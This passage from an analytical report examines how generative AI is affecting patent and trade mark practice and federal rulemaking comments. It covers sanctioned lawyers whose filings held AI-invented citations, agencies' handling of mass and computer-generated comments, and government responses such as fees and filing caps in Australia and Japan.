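The clearest incidents come from trade mark disputes, where the opposing party has a reason to check the filing. In 2024 Canada's Trademarks Opposition Board found that a party had cited a nonexistent decision in an opposition brought by Inditex, the owner of Zara. The Board disregarded the citation and warned the party that relying on false citations is serious, whether or not it is deliberate.

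In the best-known British case of the 2020s, *Pro Health Solutions v ProHealth* (2025), the judge criticised both sides. The case was an appeal from the UK Intellectual Property Office. A party without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to help write its case and filed fabricated citations, and the other side's trade mark attorney had cited real decisions that did not support the argument.

In the United States, Anthony Matos, a lawyer with no previous trade mark experience, filed a brief with the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board in September 2023. The opponent complained about three of his citations. According to USPTO's *Final Order*, the Board confirmed those faults and found four more. Three of the cited cases did not exist. Others were real, but the quotations attributed to them were invented or their contents were unrelated.

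Matos said he had found the cases through blog posts and articles online and had not read the decisions, because his firm had no access to the law reports. He admitted using an AI tool to learn how the Board worked but denied using one to draft the brief. His client still won, because the Board accepted the argument that an earlier agreement between the two businesses barred the challenge. In March 2025 the office publicly reprimanded Matos, who agreed to take two hours of training on generative AI.

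IP Ethics Law's *The Citation Snafu* suggests that Matos may eventually have admitted more extensive AI use, because the office ordered the training. The training is weak evidence of an admission, since he agreed to it in a settlement that also records his denial. The office could discipline him without deciding how much he had used AI, because he had certified a brief full of decisions he had never opened, which violates 11.18 regardless of where the citations came from.

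In European Patent Office case T 1193/23, decided in 2025, a party used ChatGPT like an expert witness, offering its answer as evidence of what a term in a patent claim meant. The appeal board was not persuaded, because the training data behind the answer was unknown and the answer could depend on how the user had phrased the question. The case did not involve invented sources.

### Invented quotations from a patent

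The office disciplined another lawyer in July 2026, this time over quotations from a patent's own file. Brian Mitchell, a registered patent attorney, represented the firearms accessories maker Magpul in a lawsuit over two patents on ammunition magazines. He had to file a chart explaining ten terms in the patents' claims. Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI* reports that the chart contained 22 citations to the patents' descriptions and 26 to the record of their examination, and that Mitchell admitted AI had fabricated nearly all of it.

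Kline (2026), in *In re Mitchell*, reports that Mitchell used one AI tool to draft the proposals and a second to review them, but the false citations still reached the court. A second model is a useful check only if it has the patent and compares each quotation with it. If it only checks whether the chart sounds right, it may miss the first model's plausible mistakes. Searching the patent for the quoted words would have been quicker and more reliable.

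Mitchell corrected the errors within a day, and the court did not sanction him, although Law360 reports that he was effectively off the case. But the patent office reprimanded him. IP Update's *Hallucinated help* notes that he had never appeared before the office, so its conduct rules can apply to a registered attorney's work in court. The public notice warns other practitioners that AI can invent quotations from a patent's record as well as statutes and cases.

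Nikolaidis (2026), in *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order*, treats the disciplinary order against Mitchell as the office's first based on AI use. That is fair if we accept Matos's denial. But Matos filed his brief in a trade mark dispute and Mitchell filed his chart in court. Both faced an opponent, and neither misled a patent examiner.

The lack of known cases of AI errors in ordinary patent examination is poor evidence that applicants make fewer errors there. An examiner who spots a wrong statement can reject the claim without mentioning AI. If the examiner misses it, the error may stay in the file until someone has enough money at stake to look for it. The patent office could learn more by taking a random sample of recent applications and asking the applicants for the laboratory records behind their reported experiments.

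AI drafts may also be good enough to make reviewers less suspicious. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports that current and former lawyers at Google and Meta told a conference in October 2026 that experienced attorneys often preferred AI-drafted applications in blind tests. Both companies develop AI, so their lawyers aren't neutral, but it is plausible that attorneys prefer the clarity and structure of AI drafts. But an attorney who preferred Hana's AI draft in a blind test couldn't tell that the second filter was never built.

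### Whether AI is swelling patent filings

Official US totals show no sudden increase in patent applications. Squires (2026), director of the US Patent and Trademark Office, testified in March 2026 that the office received about 475,200 new applications in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, about 9,300 (2%) more than the year before. The European Patent Office received about 199,000 applications in 2024, almost the same as in 2023.

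These figures don't rule out an effect from AI, since filings might have fallen without it. But they show that filings didn't grow like complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which doubled in a year. One likely reason is that a patent applicant needs an invention as well as a written application, and has to pay filing, search and examination fees, while a consumer complaint is free.

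The backlog of applications awaiting a first examination is a worse measure of AI use, because it depends on how fast examiners work as well as on how much arrives:

change in backlog = new applications − applications examined for the first time − applications withdrawn before examination.

The US patent office's backlog of unexamined applications fell from a record of almost 838,000 in January 2025 to 788,229 in September 2025, even though filings rose over the year. The office's director, John Squires, set a target of about 688,000 for September 2026. Cavanaugh, a patent lawyer, reports that the office announced in April 2026 that examiners were issuing first office actions faster than new applications were arriving, for the first time in nearly a decade.

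Some of the patent office's work may have moved to a later stage. Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* reports that these requests have risen sharply, partly because the office has worked through so many new applications. More first decisions lead to more rejections, and some rejected applicants pay for another round of examination. The increase alone is therefore not enough to show that AI-written replies are causing more requests.

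The backlog could also grow again even if applicants' filings don't change. Brachmann (2026), in *GAO Report*, reports that the Government Accountability Office considers the goals for reducing it unsustainable if workforce strain and the loss of examiners continue.

### Length, claims and filing fraud

AI may have made patent applications longer without increasing their number. The headline totals don't include page or claim counts. The office publishes most applications 18 months after their earliest filing date, so researchers could count words and claims month by month from 2018 and compare fields where attorneys adopted AI early with fields where they didn't.

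Fees would complicate the comparison. In January 2025 the office doubled the standard charge for each claim beyond the twentieth, from $100 to $200, so an application with 30 claims now costs $2,000 extra instead of $1,000. A model can quickly write more claims, but the higher fee gives the applicant a reason to delete them. If the average number of claims stayed level, AI might still be adding claims while the fee led applicants to cut others. An effect of AI would be easier to see in the length of the description, because extra pages cost little until an application passes 100 sheets.

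A patent's subject does not show whether AI drafted it. Brachmann (2026), in *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling*, describes a World Intellectual Property Organization report on patents for generative AI technology. New publications in that field grew more in 2024 and 2025 than in the whole preceding decade. A person may have drafted any of those patents, and a model may have drafted one for an unrelated invention, such as a garden chair.

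Fraud can also increase the number of filings, even without AI. In 2023 the USPTO found that someone other than the patent practitioner had entered the practitioner's signature on an application. The office imposed sanctions when the applicant did not answer its questions. The *Final Order* does not mention AI. Other applicants falsely claim "micro entity" status, which cuts most fees by 80% for qualifying inventors with modest incomes and few earlier applications.

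Partly because of such false claims, the office now requires patent applicants based abroad to use a registered US practitioner. WilmerHale's *USPTO News* (2026) gives the start date as 20 July 2026. Foreign applicants can still get a filing date without a practitioner, but the office won't accept later papers unless one signs them. The rule lets the office discipline the practitioner, but it also removes much of the benefit of AI drafting for honest inventors abroad who can't afford an American attorney. If foreign filings fall in 2027, the cost of hiring a practitioner will be a more obvious explanation than any change in AI use.

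Limited evidence suggests that AI is affecting US trade mark filings. Law360's *AI, Bulk TM Apps Might Be Spurring Intent-To-Use Increase* reports that intent-to-use applications have made up a growing share of filings over the past two years. These applications let a business claim a name before selling anything under it, so they need no specimen at the start. Attorneys suspect that AI tools make it easier to file many names at once and see which succeed.

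The share of intent-to-use applications can rise without any increase in their number. If 40 of every 100 applications were intent-to-use and the other 60 fell to 40, the share would rise from 40% to 50%. Stricter checks on specimens could reduce the other applications in this way. Trade mark filings have also surged without chatbots. The US total reached a record in fiscal 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, partly because of a wave of applications from China. Counting names per applicant would test the attorneys' theory better than measuring the share.

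### AI-written publications as prior art

AI could add to examiners' work even if nobody used it to draft patent applications, because examiners also have to search the published literature, and AI can add to that literature. In 2016, the artist Alexander Reben's *All Prior Art* project used software to recombine the text of existing patents and published the results, aiming to keep ideas free for everyone. A current model could produce far more coherent descriptions of inventions that nobody has made.

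Under US patent law, whether an earlier document counts against a patent application depends on whether it was available to the public and what it disclosed. The law does not expressly require a human author. In April 2024, the USPTO asked for public comments on whether AI-generated disclosures should count as prior art, and whether they should get the usual presumption that a skilled person could make what they describe.

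That presumption could hurt Hana. Suppose a website publishes an AI-written list of 10,000 untested filter coatings, including hers, a year before she files. An examiner who finds the list may reject her claim as not new, and Hana would then have to show that a skilled person could not have made the filter from that entry. Preparing this evidence can cost more than the website's owner spent on the entire list.

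Some AI-written publications are harmless. If a published list clearly explains how to make a simple variation on a known filter, it may rightly stop a company from patenting that variation. Examiners should judge any document, whether written by AI or a person, by how well it teaches readers to make what it describes.

There is little direct evidence yet of how much AI-written material turns up in patent searches. The patent office could estimate the AI-written share of the articles examiners cited each year, using the method Liang and colleagues applied to consumer complaints, and see whether that share is rising. It would also need to record how much time examiners spend on documents they open and reject, since those don't appear in the citations.

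Better search tools could offset some of the extra reading, but few applicants have joined the office's latest experiment. Its pilot programme, launched in October 2025, uses AI to select up to ten earlier documents and sends applicants the list before examination begins. By 16 April 2026 the office had granted only 76 requests to join, out of 3,200 places, and had waived the $450 fee to attract more. One attorney told IPWatchdog that three of the ten documents in his results were barely relevant and the other seven "missed the mark by miles". His complaint concerns one application, so it is weak evidence of the tool's average accuracy. A fair test would run the tool on applications that examiners have already decided and count how many of the documents they relied on for rejections appear in its lists.

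## Weighing and answering comments on proposed rules

US agencies have to answer every significant public comment before they issue a rule, whether or not the commenter used AI. If an official overlooks a point in one, a court can strike down a national regulation, a larger consequence than in patent examination, where an examiner who misses an invented experiment may grant one bad patent. Officials therefore have to work out which comments need an answer and whether their factual claims are true.

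### What makes a comment significant

The Supreme Court restated the duty to respond to significant comments in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), which the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) cites as the leading authority. The test for significance comes from older cases. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that commenters must show why an agency's alleged mistake could affect the result, not just claim that the agency made one. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), the same court added that the point, if true, must be able to change the rule.

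An agency that doesn't answer important comments may be unable to enforce its rule. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), the rule required processors to heat smoked fish enough to prevent botulism. Commenters warned the Food and Drug Administration that this would ruin smoked whitefish as a product. The agency might have had a good answer, but because it never replied, a federal appeals court refused to enforce the rule against a whitefish processor.

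A single person can raise a significant point. In 2019 Douglas Carlson, a postal customer, persuaded the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to overturn a five-cent rise in the price of a stamp, partly because the Postal Regulatory Commission had not properly answered his comments.

Agencies can find it hard to predict which comments a court will consider significant. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court paused a plan to cut ozone pollution in 23 states. Five justices thought the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to explain whether the plan would still make sense if some of those states dropped out. The four dissenters doubted that any commenter had clearly raised that objection. Such a decision gives a cautious agency reason to answer even half-developed points.

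Agencies still don't have to reply to everything. "I oppose this rule" needs no answer.

### One new point among a thousand letters

An agency can answer a thousand comments at once if they all make the same argument, but it has a second argument to answer if even one of them adds something new.

Suppose the agency in charge of the harbour moorings also proposes yearly safety inspections. It estimates that an inspection costs $150, so inspecting 20,000 moorings would cost their owners $3 million a year. It values the damage prevented at $5 million and justifies the rule by the difference. The boating club then organises 1,000 letters, all reworded by chatbots. Two of them are almost the same:

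- Ivan writes that yearly inspections will cost small boat owners too much.
- Julia writes that yearly inspections will cost small boat owners too much, and that the only licensed diver in her harbour charges $400. She attaches the diver's price list.

The agency can answer Ivan and 998 other letters by pointing to its estimate, but Julia has given it a reason to doubt that estimate. The total cost would equal the $5 million benefit if each of the 20,000 inspections cost $250, and her figure is well above that. A letter reporting a price of $160 would hardly matter, because the total cost would rise only to $3.2 million.

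Staff can phone the diver to confirm the price, and then ask a sample of other harbours what they pay.

| What staff find | Yearly cost | What the agency can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can confirm the $400 price, and other harbours pay $150 | $3.0 million | Keep the estimate and explain what staff checked |
| 2,000 moorings pay $400 and the rest pay $150 | $3.5 million | Correct the estimate, and keep the rule or exempt the expensive harbours |
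| Every mooring pays $400 | $8.0 million | Change or drop the rule, or find another justification for it |

The agency should answer Julia in all three cases. In the first, a chatbot may have invented the price list, but a court can't tell that the agency looked into it unless the agency says so. Stating briefly that staff could not confirm the price, then giving the results of their own survey, protects the rule much better than not replying.

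Sampling is a poor way to find Julia's letter, or a single invented reference in a long list. Staff who read a random half of the letters would have only a 50% chance of seeing hers. A sample can show what most letters argue, but a person or a program has to read every letter to be sure of finding a point that only one makes.

Grouping software can set aside the repeated text, which in Julia's case would leave one sentence and an attachment. But chatbots pad letters with general remarks about fairness and local character, so 1,000 reworded letters could still leave a lot to read. It makes sense for staff to start with the attachments and any sentences that contain a number, a named place or a source, though some of what they find will be invented.

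### Official advice since 2021

In June 2021 the Administrative Conference adopted recommendations on three kinds of comment. They are not binding.

| Kind of comment | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Mass comments | Give agencies a shared tool for grouping duplicates. Invite organisers to send one comment with many signatures. If the agency posts only one example, include all the copies in the reported total and explain how people can check that theirs arrived. |
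| Computer-generated comments | Where feasible, flag them or store them separately, and record this in the docket. Use a test that the commenter is human. In the final rule, identify any that the agency knowingly relies on. |
| Falsely attributed comments | Let people report misuse of their names, even after the deadline, and ask the agency to remove or anonymise the comment. If the agency relies on such a comment, put an anonymised copy in the docket. |

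The advice on mass and falsely attributed comments is still useful because an agency can check the relevant facts by comparing texts or asking people. The advice on computer-generated comments is harder to follow. The Conference adopted it 17 months before ChatGPT appeared and defined these comments as ones whose substance came from software, not people. Comments that a program generates on behalf of no particular person fit that definition. Julia's probably doesn't, because she supplied the price herself and had a chatbot write the letter, but an agency that relied on an AI-text detector would flag both kinds.

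The distinction may matter legally, because the Administrative Procedure Act gives "interested persons" the right to comment. The Conference noted that computer-generated comments might raise an issue under that phrase, but didn't settle it. It also left open how much weight agencies should give to any of the three kinds of comments, or to the number of comments on each side.

In 2024, Revesz, who then ran the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews major federal rules, described several measures that followed an order from President Biden. The office had set up an informal working group in which dozens of officials shared ways of handling comments. It was also working with the General Services Administration on more checks when comments are submitted, beyond the existing reCAPTCHA test on regulations.gov. Revesz thought AI drafting could help newcomers,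 and he saw the use of AI in mass campaigns as the main difficulty.

The most concrete result was a tool for removing duplicates, which one agency used to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. If each comment took two minutes to read, the full set would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work, and the smaller set would take 1,000 hours. The tool's value depends heavily on how many of the other 270,000 comments contained small additions like Julia's, which Revesz did not report. The agency lost nothing if the tool grouped only identical texts, but if it also grouped near-matches, someone needed to check the differences.

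The Conference returned to the subject in April 2026, when it advertised for consultants to study how agencies receive, analyse and answer comments, including their use of contractors and AI. According to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026), the total fee is no more than $25,000, and the consultants are expected to take part in a meeting of the full Conference in December 2027 or June 2028. Marcum and Paine mention the public request for information that followed in October, and PolicyRisk's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions* (2026) gives the deadline for replies as 28 December 2026. Agencies will therefore have to work with the 2021 advice for at least another year.

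### The Comment Integrity and Management Act

Congress could act sooner. In 2026 Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced H.R. 9643, which would turn some of the Conference's advice into law. The text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), would require agencies to:

- verify as far as possible, when someone submits a comment online, that the submitter is a human being
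- label mass comments
- adopt a policy within a year on how they post and consider mass and computer-generated comments.

The bill would also let an agency post one example from a mass campaign, as long as it showed how many matching comments it had received. The Office of Management and Budget would have 240 days to issue guidance, and the Government Accountability Office would have two years to report on how common computer-generated comments are and how to identify them.

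The human check concerns who submits a comment, not who wrote it. Ivan would pass after pasting in a chatbot's letter. A union that used a program to upload 5,000 letters from real members might fail, even if every member had written their own. Regulations.gov has a channel for bulk uploads, so the guidance would need to explain how the check applies to them.

If the agency posted only Ivan's letter to represent the campaign, the public would never see Julia's price list. Staff would still have to consider the list, but other boat owners could not confirm or dispute the price, and a court or journalist would find it harder to notice if the agency had overlooked it. The bill allows agencies to post one example of comments that are "substantively identical", so an agency could avoid the problem by treating any comment with a new fact as separate.

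The bill states that nothing in it affects how an agency considers a mass comment, and it calls such comments a vital part of the process. It has no matching sentence for computer-generated comments, which it defines as those whose substance comes mainly from software, so an agency might adopt a policy of giving them less weight. The agency would still have to answer significant comments, since the bill doesn't change Section 553, but people who used AI for help with English might reasonably worry about how officials would treat their comments.

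The House Oversight Committee took up the bill on 22 July 2026. An amendment published for the meeting kept the human check (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The committee approved an amended version by 24 votes to 19 (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2026). The vote split entirely along party lines, with Republicans in favour and Democrats against, according to Legis1. LegiScan lists no later action. The full House and the Senate must both pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, or its supporters will have to start again.

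They have done so once already. The new bill's draft still carries the number of the 2024 version, H.R. 7528, which expired with the previous Congress. Quick passage is unlikely this time because the vote split along party lines, and most bills need some support from both parties in the Senate.

### Agencies that use AI to read comments

Staff or contractors usually sort the comments first and pass them to subject experts, according to *Increasing Efficiency in Rule Making with Natural Language Processing*, a summary of a federal project to speed up this work. The experts pick out the comments that apply to their part of the rule, and the agency answers them in the final rule. The summary calls this process costly and inefficient, and notes that it varies from office to office.

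Some agencies now use AI to sort comments. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a generative AI tool that classifies each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral on a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments into categories and detect their sentiment. Neither agency appears to have published accuracy figures for its tool or explained how often staff check the results.

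Sorting comments by opinion helps describe public reaction, but it does little to help an agency meet its legal duty. Both tools could correctly classify Ivan and Julia as opponents of the inspections and leave staff unaware that one of them had supplied a price. A supporter of the rule can also raise a significant point, such as the existence of a cheaper kind of inspection.

Even a tool that looks for new points could seem much better than it is. Suppose 20 of 10,000 comments each make one new point. A tool that never finds any would still classify 99.8% of the comments correctly. A tool that found 90% of the new points would miss two, and the agency could lose in court over either one.

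Spot checks of the comments the tool sets aside are worth doing but can't rule out such a miss. If staff read 300 of them at random and find nothing new, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, or nearly 100 comments in a docket of this size. An agency would learn more by running the tool on a closed docket in which staff had already identified the new points by hand, and counting how many of them the tool found. The test should include points that appear in only one comment and points buried in long attachments.

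Lee's article also raises a legal concern. Agencies must show reasoned decision-making, but Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, points out that people generally can't tell how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. How serious this is depends on how the agency uses the tool. Courts normally judge an agency by the reasons it publishes and the documents it had, and they seldom ask what an official was thinking. If AI only sorts the comments, and staff read them and write the reasons, a court can review those reasons as usual. The agency's main risk is then that the sorting causes staff to miss a significant comment.

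The risk is greater if the tool decides which arguments are weak or drafts the answers. If an agency rejects Julia's price only because the software gave it a low score, it has no reason it can defend. Its lawyers can't supply a better one later, because courts consider only the explanation the agency gave when it made the decision. Officials can reduce this risk by writing down why they accepted or rejected each significant point, with a link to the comment. They would have to do much the same if contractors had sorted the comments.

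### Do comments change rules?

The research that Tran and colleagues reviewed suggests that comments sometimes change rules, and that those with data are more likely to. Who sends them may matter too. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee examined about 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. They found that final rules moved towards what business commenters wanted but not towards what others wanted.

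This doesn't prove that the comments caused the changes. Businesses also lobby officials in private, and their comments may contain more of the cost data that agencies need. If the data explains much of the difference, AI could help ordinary people catch up by showing them which facts an agency would find useful. It could also help them imitate the style of an expert comment without supplying any facts. The agency would then spend more time checking, and the commenters would gain nothing.

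Cases in which AI comments swayed a federal rule are hard to find, though it is easy to imagine how they could. The fake comments on net neutrality did not stop the Federal Communications Commission from voting for repeal in December 2017, about seven months after formally proposing it. But the majority already favoured repeal, so the case doesn't show how large numbers of fake comments would affect undecided commissioners. Emails of disputed origin may have influenced the South Coast vote on gas appliances, but that decision was made by a regional board free to respond to local opinion, whereas a federal agency is supposed to decide on the evidence.

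AI comments could more plausibly delay a rule. Both Revesz and the Administrative Conference warned that large numbers of comments can hold rules up, though neither measured the delay. Software can now group repeated text, so an opponent could cause more trouble by asking a model for 400 different technical objections. If each took three hours to check and answer, they would add 1,200 hours of work, or about six weeks for a team of five. This would be a real burden but would not normally stop a rule. Many of the objections would also fail the *Portland Cement* test, because they wouldn't show why the supposed mistake mattered.

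The opponent might gain more from the objections the agency failed to answer. If staff overlooked three of the 400, the opponent could go to court over them. Agencies can limit this risk by organising their answers around the decisions in the rule, such as how much an inspection costs or who must have one, so that one full explanation covers many objections.

An agency could also avoid the work by not asking for comments. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) found that agencies still use the "good cause" exception and other mechanisms to issue rules without public comment. There is no evidence that AI is the reason. A court would be unlikely to accept fear of too many comments as good cause. Skipping the comment period would also prevent Julia from commenting, along with the people flooding the docket.

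### When the agency cites a study that does not exist

The clearest case of apparently fabricated references in a federal agency's own reasoning comes from a grant programme to prevent teenage pregnancy. Congress has funded the programme's local projects since 2010 and provided $101 million for 2026. By law, three-quarters of the project money goes to repeating programmes that rigorous studies have shown to work, and the rest goes to testing new ones.

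On 23 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services published two notices setting new conditions for these grants. Applicants would have to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which the notices defined as understanding how a healthy body functions. Three days later the department ended almost all the existing grants. Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued.

Judge Christopher Cooper ruled on 19 August, giving his reasons in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026). The notices cited seven articles, and Kate Talmor stated in a declaration for the plaintiffs that she could not find five of them as cited. Two of the five appeared to be entirely made up, and the other three resembled articles from different journals. Cooper wrote that the notices relied on studies that seemed either not to exist or not to support the claims they were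 cited for, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

He did not find that anyone had used AI, and the case did not depend on whether anyone had. Someone at the department could have looked up all seven articles in 42 minutes, at six minutes each.

The references were also only a small part of the case. Cooper thought the department had probably acted unreasonably for several other reasons:

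- It did not define important terms, such as "normalizing" sexual activity.
- It offered no evidence for requiring every project to teach abstinence, and the plaintiffs' evidence that abstinence-only teaching is generally ineffective went unanswered.
- It required proven programmes to include body literacy, while acknowledging that hardly any standards for teaching it existed.
- It abandoned earlier policies, such as five-year grants, without explaining why.

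The judge would very likely have reached the same result if all seven references had been real. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026) overstates their role, reporting that he blocked the changes after ruling that officials had backed them with studies that appear not to exist.

The decision is also preliminary, and the government can appeal it. Cooper (2026), in *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, stopped the department from applying the new policy until he gives a final ruling. He did not restore the grants it had ended, because he was not sure his court had the power to do so. The department had barely defended its reasoning, arguing that there was no time for a full discussion. Cooper may see the references differently once the department has explained where they came from.

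US law has no special rule for fabricated references in an agency's decision. A court applies the ordinary test from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), under which an agency acts unlawfully if, among other things, its explanation runs counter to the evidence it had. If the agency's $5 million estimate of the damage prevented by mooring inspections came from one invented study, the estimate would have no support and the rule would probably fail this test. If three real studies gave similar figures, the rule could still be reasonable without the invented one. Citing a real study under the wrong journal would matter even less, as long as the study supported the figure.

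The government's lawyers could not save the rule by finding a genuine study during the lawsuit. The agency itself would have to reconsider the decision and publish new reasons, possibly after another round of comments. That could take far longer than the original check.

The grant notices did not go through notice and comment, so the public had no formal chance to check the references before the department acted on them. In ordinary rulemaking, courts have long expected agencies to disclose the main studies behind a proposal, partly so that commenters can test them. A comment reporting that the study behind the $5 million figure does not exist is clearly significant. AI may help residents and small groups check long lists of references that they would never have looked up by hand.

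In no known case has a fabricated reference from a public comment ended up in a US agency's final reasoning. Nothing in Cooper's account of the seven articles suggests that the department took them from an outside submission. HealthDay notes that they were not the first suspected AI citations in federal health policy. The best-known earlier example is the *Make America Healthy Again* report of May 2025, which a government commission produced. Journalists found that it cited several studies that did not exist. In Australia, opponents of the Moonlight Range wind farm sent false references to the government, but the minister denied relying on them.

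The lack of a known case is only moderately reassuring. Agencies often write that "commenters provided studies" without naming who sent each one, so an outsider may not be able to trace a bad reference to the commenter who sent it. AI summaries could make this harder. If a tool reduces Julia's letter to "evidence shows that inspections cost $400", an official who reads only the summary can't see that the evidence was one unchecked price list. Before relying on a claim in the final rule, staff should open the original source and record which comment it came from.

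## Limits on filing and redesigned forms

Looking up a cited study, phoning a diver about his prices and answering a new objection all take staff time. An agency short of time can reduce what people send or increase what its staff can handle. It can introduce a fee or a filing limit within weeks, while a better system may take years. Agencies under pressure therefore tend to start with fees and limits, the measures most likely to turn away people with good claims.

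### What governments have done so far

Schmitz and colleagues recorded an explicit government response in about 47 of their 84 cases (56%). Most responses were small, and some were only guidance on using AI. Governments made filing harder in 14 cases (17%), changed part of the service in 13 (15%) and introduced AI tools in 21 (25%). These counts total 48, so at least one government responded in more than one way.

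| Approach | Examples | How soon it can start | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make filing harder | Fees, caps per person, appointments in person | Quickly | Deters poorer and less digitally skilled people most |
| Make success worth less | Lower payments, narrower eligibility, fines for failed claims | After a political decision | Also hits people with good claims |
| Redesign the service | Structured forms, digital identity, payments without an application | Often after years | Expensive, and may need new laws |
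| Process submissions with AI | Sorting, drafting letters, handling routine cases | One step at a time | Legal limits on automated decisions, and dependence on a supplier |

Some of the recorded responses were well targeted. After a surge in objections to property valuations, the Netherlands stopped intermediary firms from collecting fees on certain types of request, but homeowners could still object. South Korea introduced a service for verifying case numbers in its electronic civil courts, which could catch invented precedents without requiring honest filers to do anything extra.

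Officials in Germany and Japan dismissed consultation responses in batches. This clears a backlog, but it can also discard a response that contains a new fact.

Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to keep most services running, because fees and limits controlled earlier surges. They did not measure whether any of the responses they recorded worked.

### Scoring a planning service for risk

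The study's risk matrix lists 13 factors that may predict how likely a service is to be flooded with requests and how serious a flood would be. The table applies the main factors to an English council's handling of house extensions. It treats applications and objections separately because people file them in very different ways.

| Factor | Applying to extend a house | Objecting to the extension |
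|---|---|---|
| Can widely available AI do the work? | Partly, since someone still has to measure and draw the house | Yes, any chatbot can write the letter |
| Does the service accept free text? | Some, alongside forms and drawings | Yes, often at any length |
| How much demand did the effort hold back? | Little, because building costs matter far more | A lot, because residents had to know which grounds count |
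| What does success bring? | A more valuable house, though the owner needs only one permission | Perhaps no building next door |
| Can staff absorb a surge? | Not easily, as an officer assesses each case | Not easily, as the same officer reads the letters |
| What does the law require? | A decision, normally within 8 weeks, with full reasons for a refusal | Consideration, but no individual reply |
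| What does a success cost the public? | Little | Little, unless the applicant appeals |
| Overall risk | Unlikely to flood, but serious if it does | Likely to flood, with moderate effects |

A cap on applications would therefore not help the council, because 50 long objections to a single extension can make the officer miss the deadline on that application.

These scores are judgements, and another planner might reasonably change several of them. The researchers built the matrix from theory and earlier surges and have not tested whether it predicts anything. They think the risk is highest where a successful claim brings money and where complicated rules used to deter people from filing, as with tax returns and court claims. Planning objections are less worrying by that standard.

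### Fees for information requests in Australia

In September 2025 the Australian government introduced a bill that would have allowed fees for federal freedom-of-information requests and for reviews of the decisions on them. Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 2*, part of a Senate committee's report on the bill, describes the plan and the debate over it. Regulations would later have set the amount, broadly in line with the A$30 to A$57.65 that most states and territories charge. People asking for their own records would have paid nothing, and the regulations would have had to allow waivers or reductions for financial hardship.

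The government said a fee would deter frivolous requests and protect staff time for genuine ones. It also cited AI, and the Attorney-General's Department told the committee that some agencies were receiving AI-assisted requests that were often very long and hard to understand. But agencies weren't legally required to record such requests, and Region (2025), an Australian news site, reported that officials admitted they couldn't identify requests from AI bots or say whether there were any.

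The workload was real, whatever its cause. Public servants spent more than a million hours on requests in 2023–24, or about 29 hours per request. The next year, agencies received 43,456 requests, an increase of 25%. A fee would have applied only to the 26% that were not for personal information, or roughly 11,300 requests. At A$50 each, it would have raised about A$565,000, or A$13 for every request in the system. A fee that small can save significant staff time only by discouraging people from making requests.

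The Australian Lawyers Alliance argued that the A$50 fee would deter the wrong people. Foreign governments and big businesses can easily pay it, but a small news outlet that files 100 requests a year would owe A$5,000. The Centre for Public Integrity, a research group, added that hardship waivers can be difficult to negotiate.

A fee could still work against a campaign that depends on casual supporters. Requests to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, rose by 2,288% in one year. Most came through one website, and many belonged to a campaign meant to use up the regulator's time. Far fewer people might have joined in if they each had to pay A$50. But a wealthy sponsor could have paid their fees, and anyone asking for their own records would have been exempt.

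The same bill would have let agencies refuse a request likely to take more than 40 hours to process. Unlike the fee, this limit directly addressed oversized requests, but it would also have applied to serious work. Emily Mitchell, an investigative researcher, listed investigations that would have exceeded it, including one into hundreds of incidents in immigration detention. The Law Council of Australia pointed out that an agency with badly organised files needs more hours to find the same documents, so it could refuse more requests.

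Parliament of Australia's *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* (2025) records that the lower house passed the bill on 6 November 2025 and the government dropped it on 5 March 2026. InDaily Queensland's *Labor scraps controversial freedom of information bill* (2026) attributes the decision to staunch opposition from other parties and transparency groups, which also disliked the bill's ban on anonymous requests. The fee never took effect, so it is unknown how many requests it would have prevented. In LSJ's *Government backs down on FOI law reforms*, Clancy Moore of Transparency International Australia welcomed the decision but said delay and under-resourcing remained.

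The committee also heard a more promising proposal, supported by several agencies, to let people get their own records without a freedom-of-information request. This could remove up to three-quarters of requests from the system without deterring anyone. Staff would still have to find and check the documents, which average about 175 pages a request at the Department of Home Affairs, but a standard form could at least make clear what each person wants.

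### Blocking repeated comments in Japan

Japan's recent long-term energy plan, which favoured nuclear power, attracted 41,421 public comments. Masaki (2025), in *アメリカの規則制定手続における大量コメント問題*, an article on mass comments, describes news reports that people had shared draft texts on social media, some written with AI, and that some people had competed to post the most comments or to get a round receipt number. According to a Sankei newspaper report summarised in *Massive public comment submission with generated AI* (2025), 46 people sent 3,940 of the comments. The economy ministry suspected they had used AI.

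In March 2025 senior Japanese officials discussed refusing repeated copies of a text from the same internet address. It is unclear whether they acted on the idea. Schmitz and colleagues list Japan as having blocked comments by address, while Masaki describes only a proposal.

Even a perfect block would have made little difference to the workload. If each of the 46 people had got one comment through, the total would have fallen by 3,894, or about 9%. The proposed rule would also have been easy to avoid, because a chatbot can word every comment differently. In the Idaho experiment, Weiss's program kept submitting comments from other addresses after the site appeared to block it. The rule would have caused more trouble for honest people, because colleagues in one office often share an internet address. If ten of them sent their union's template, the site might accept only one.

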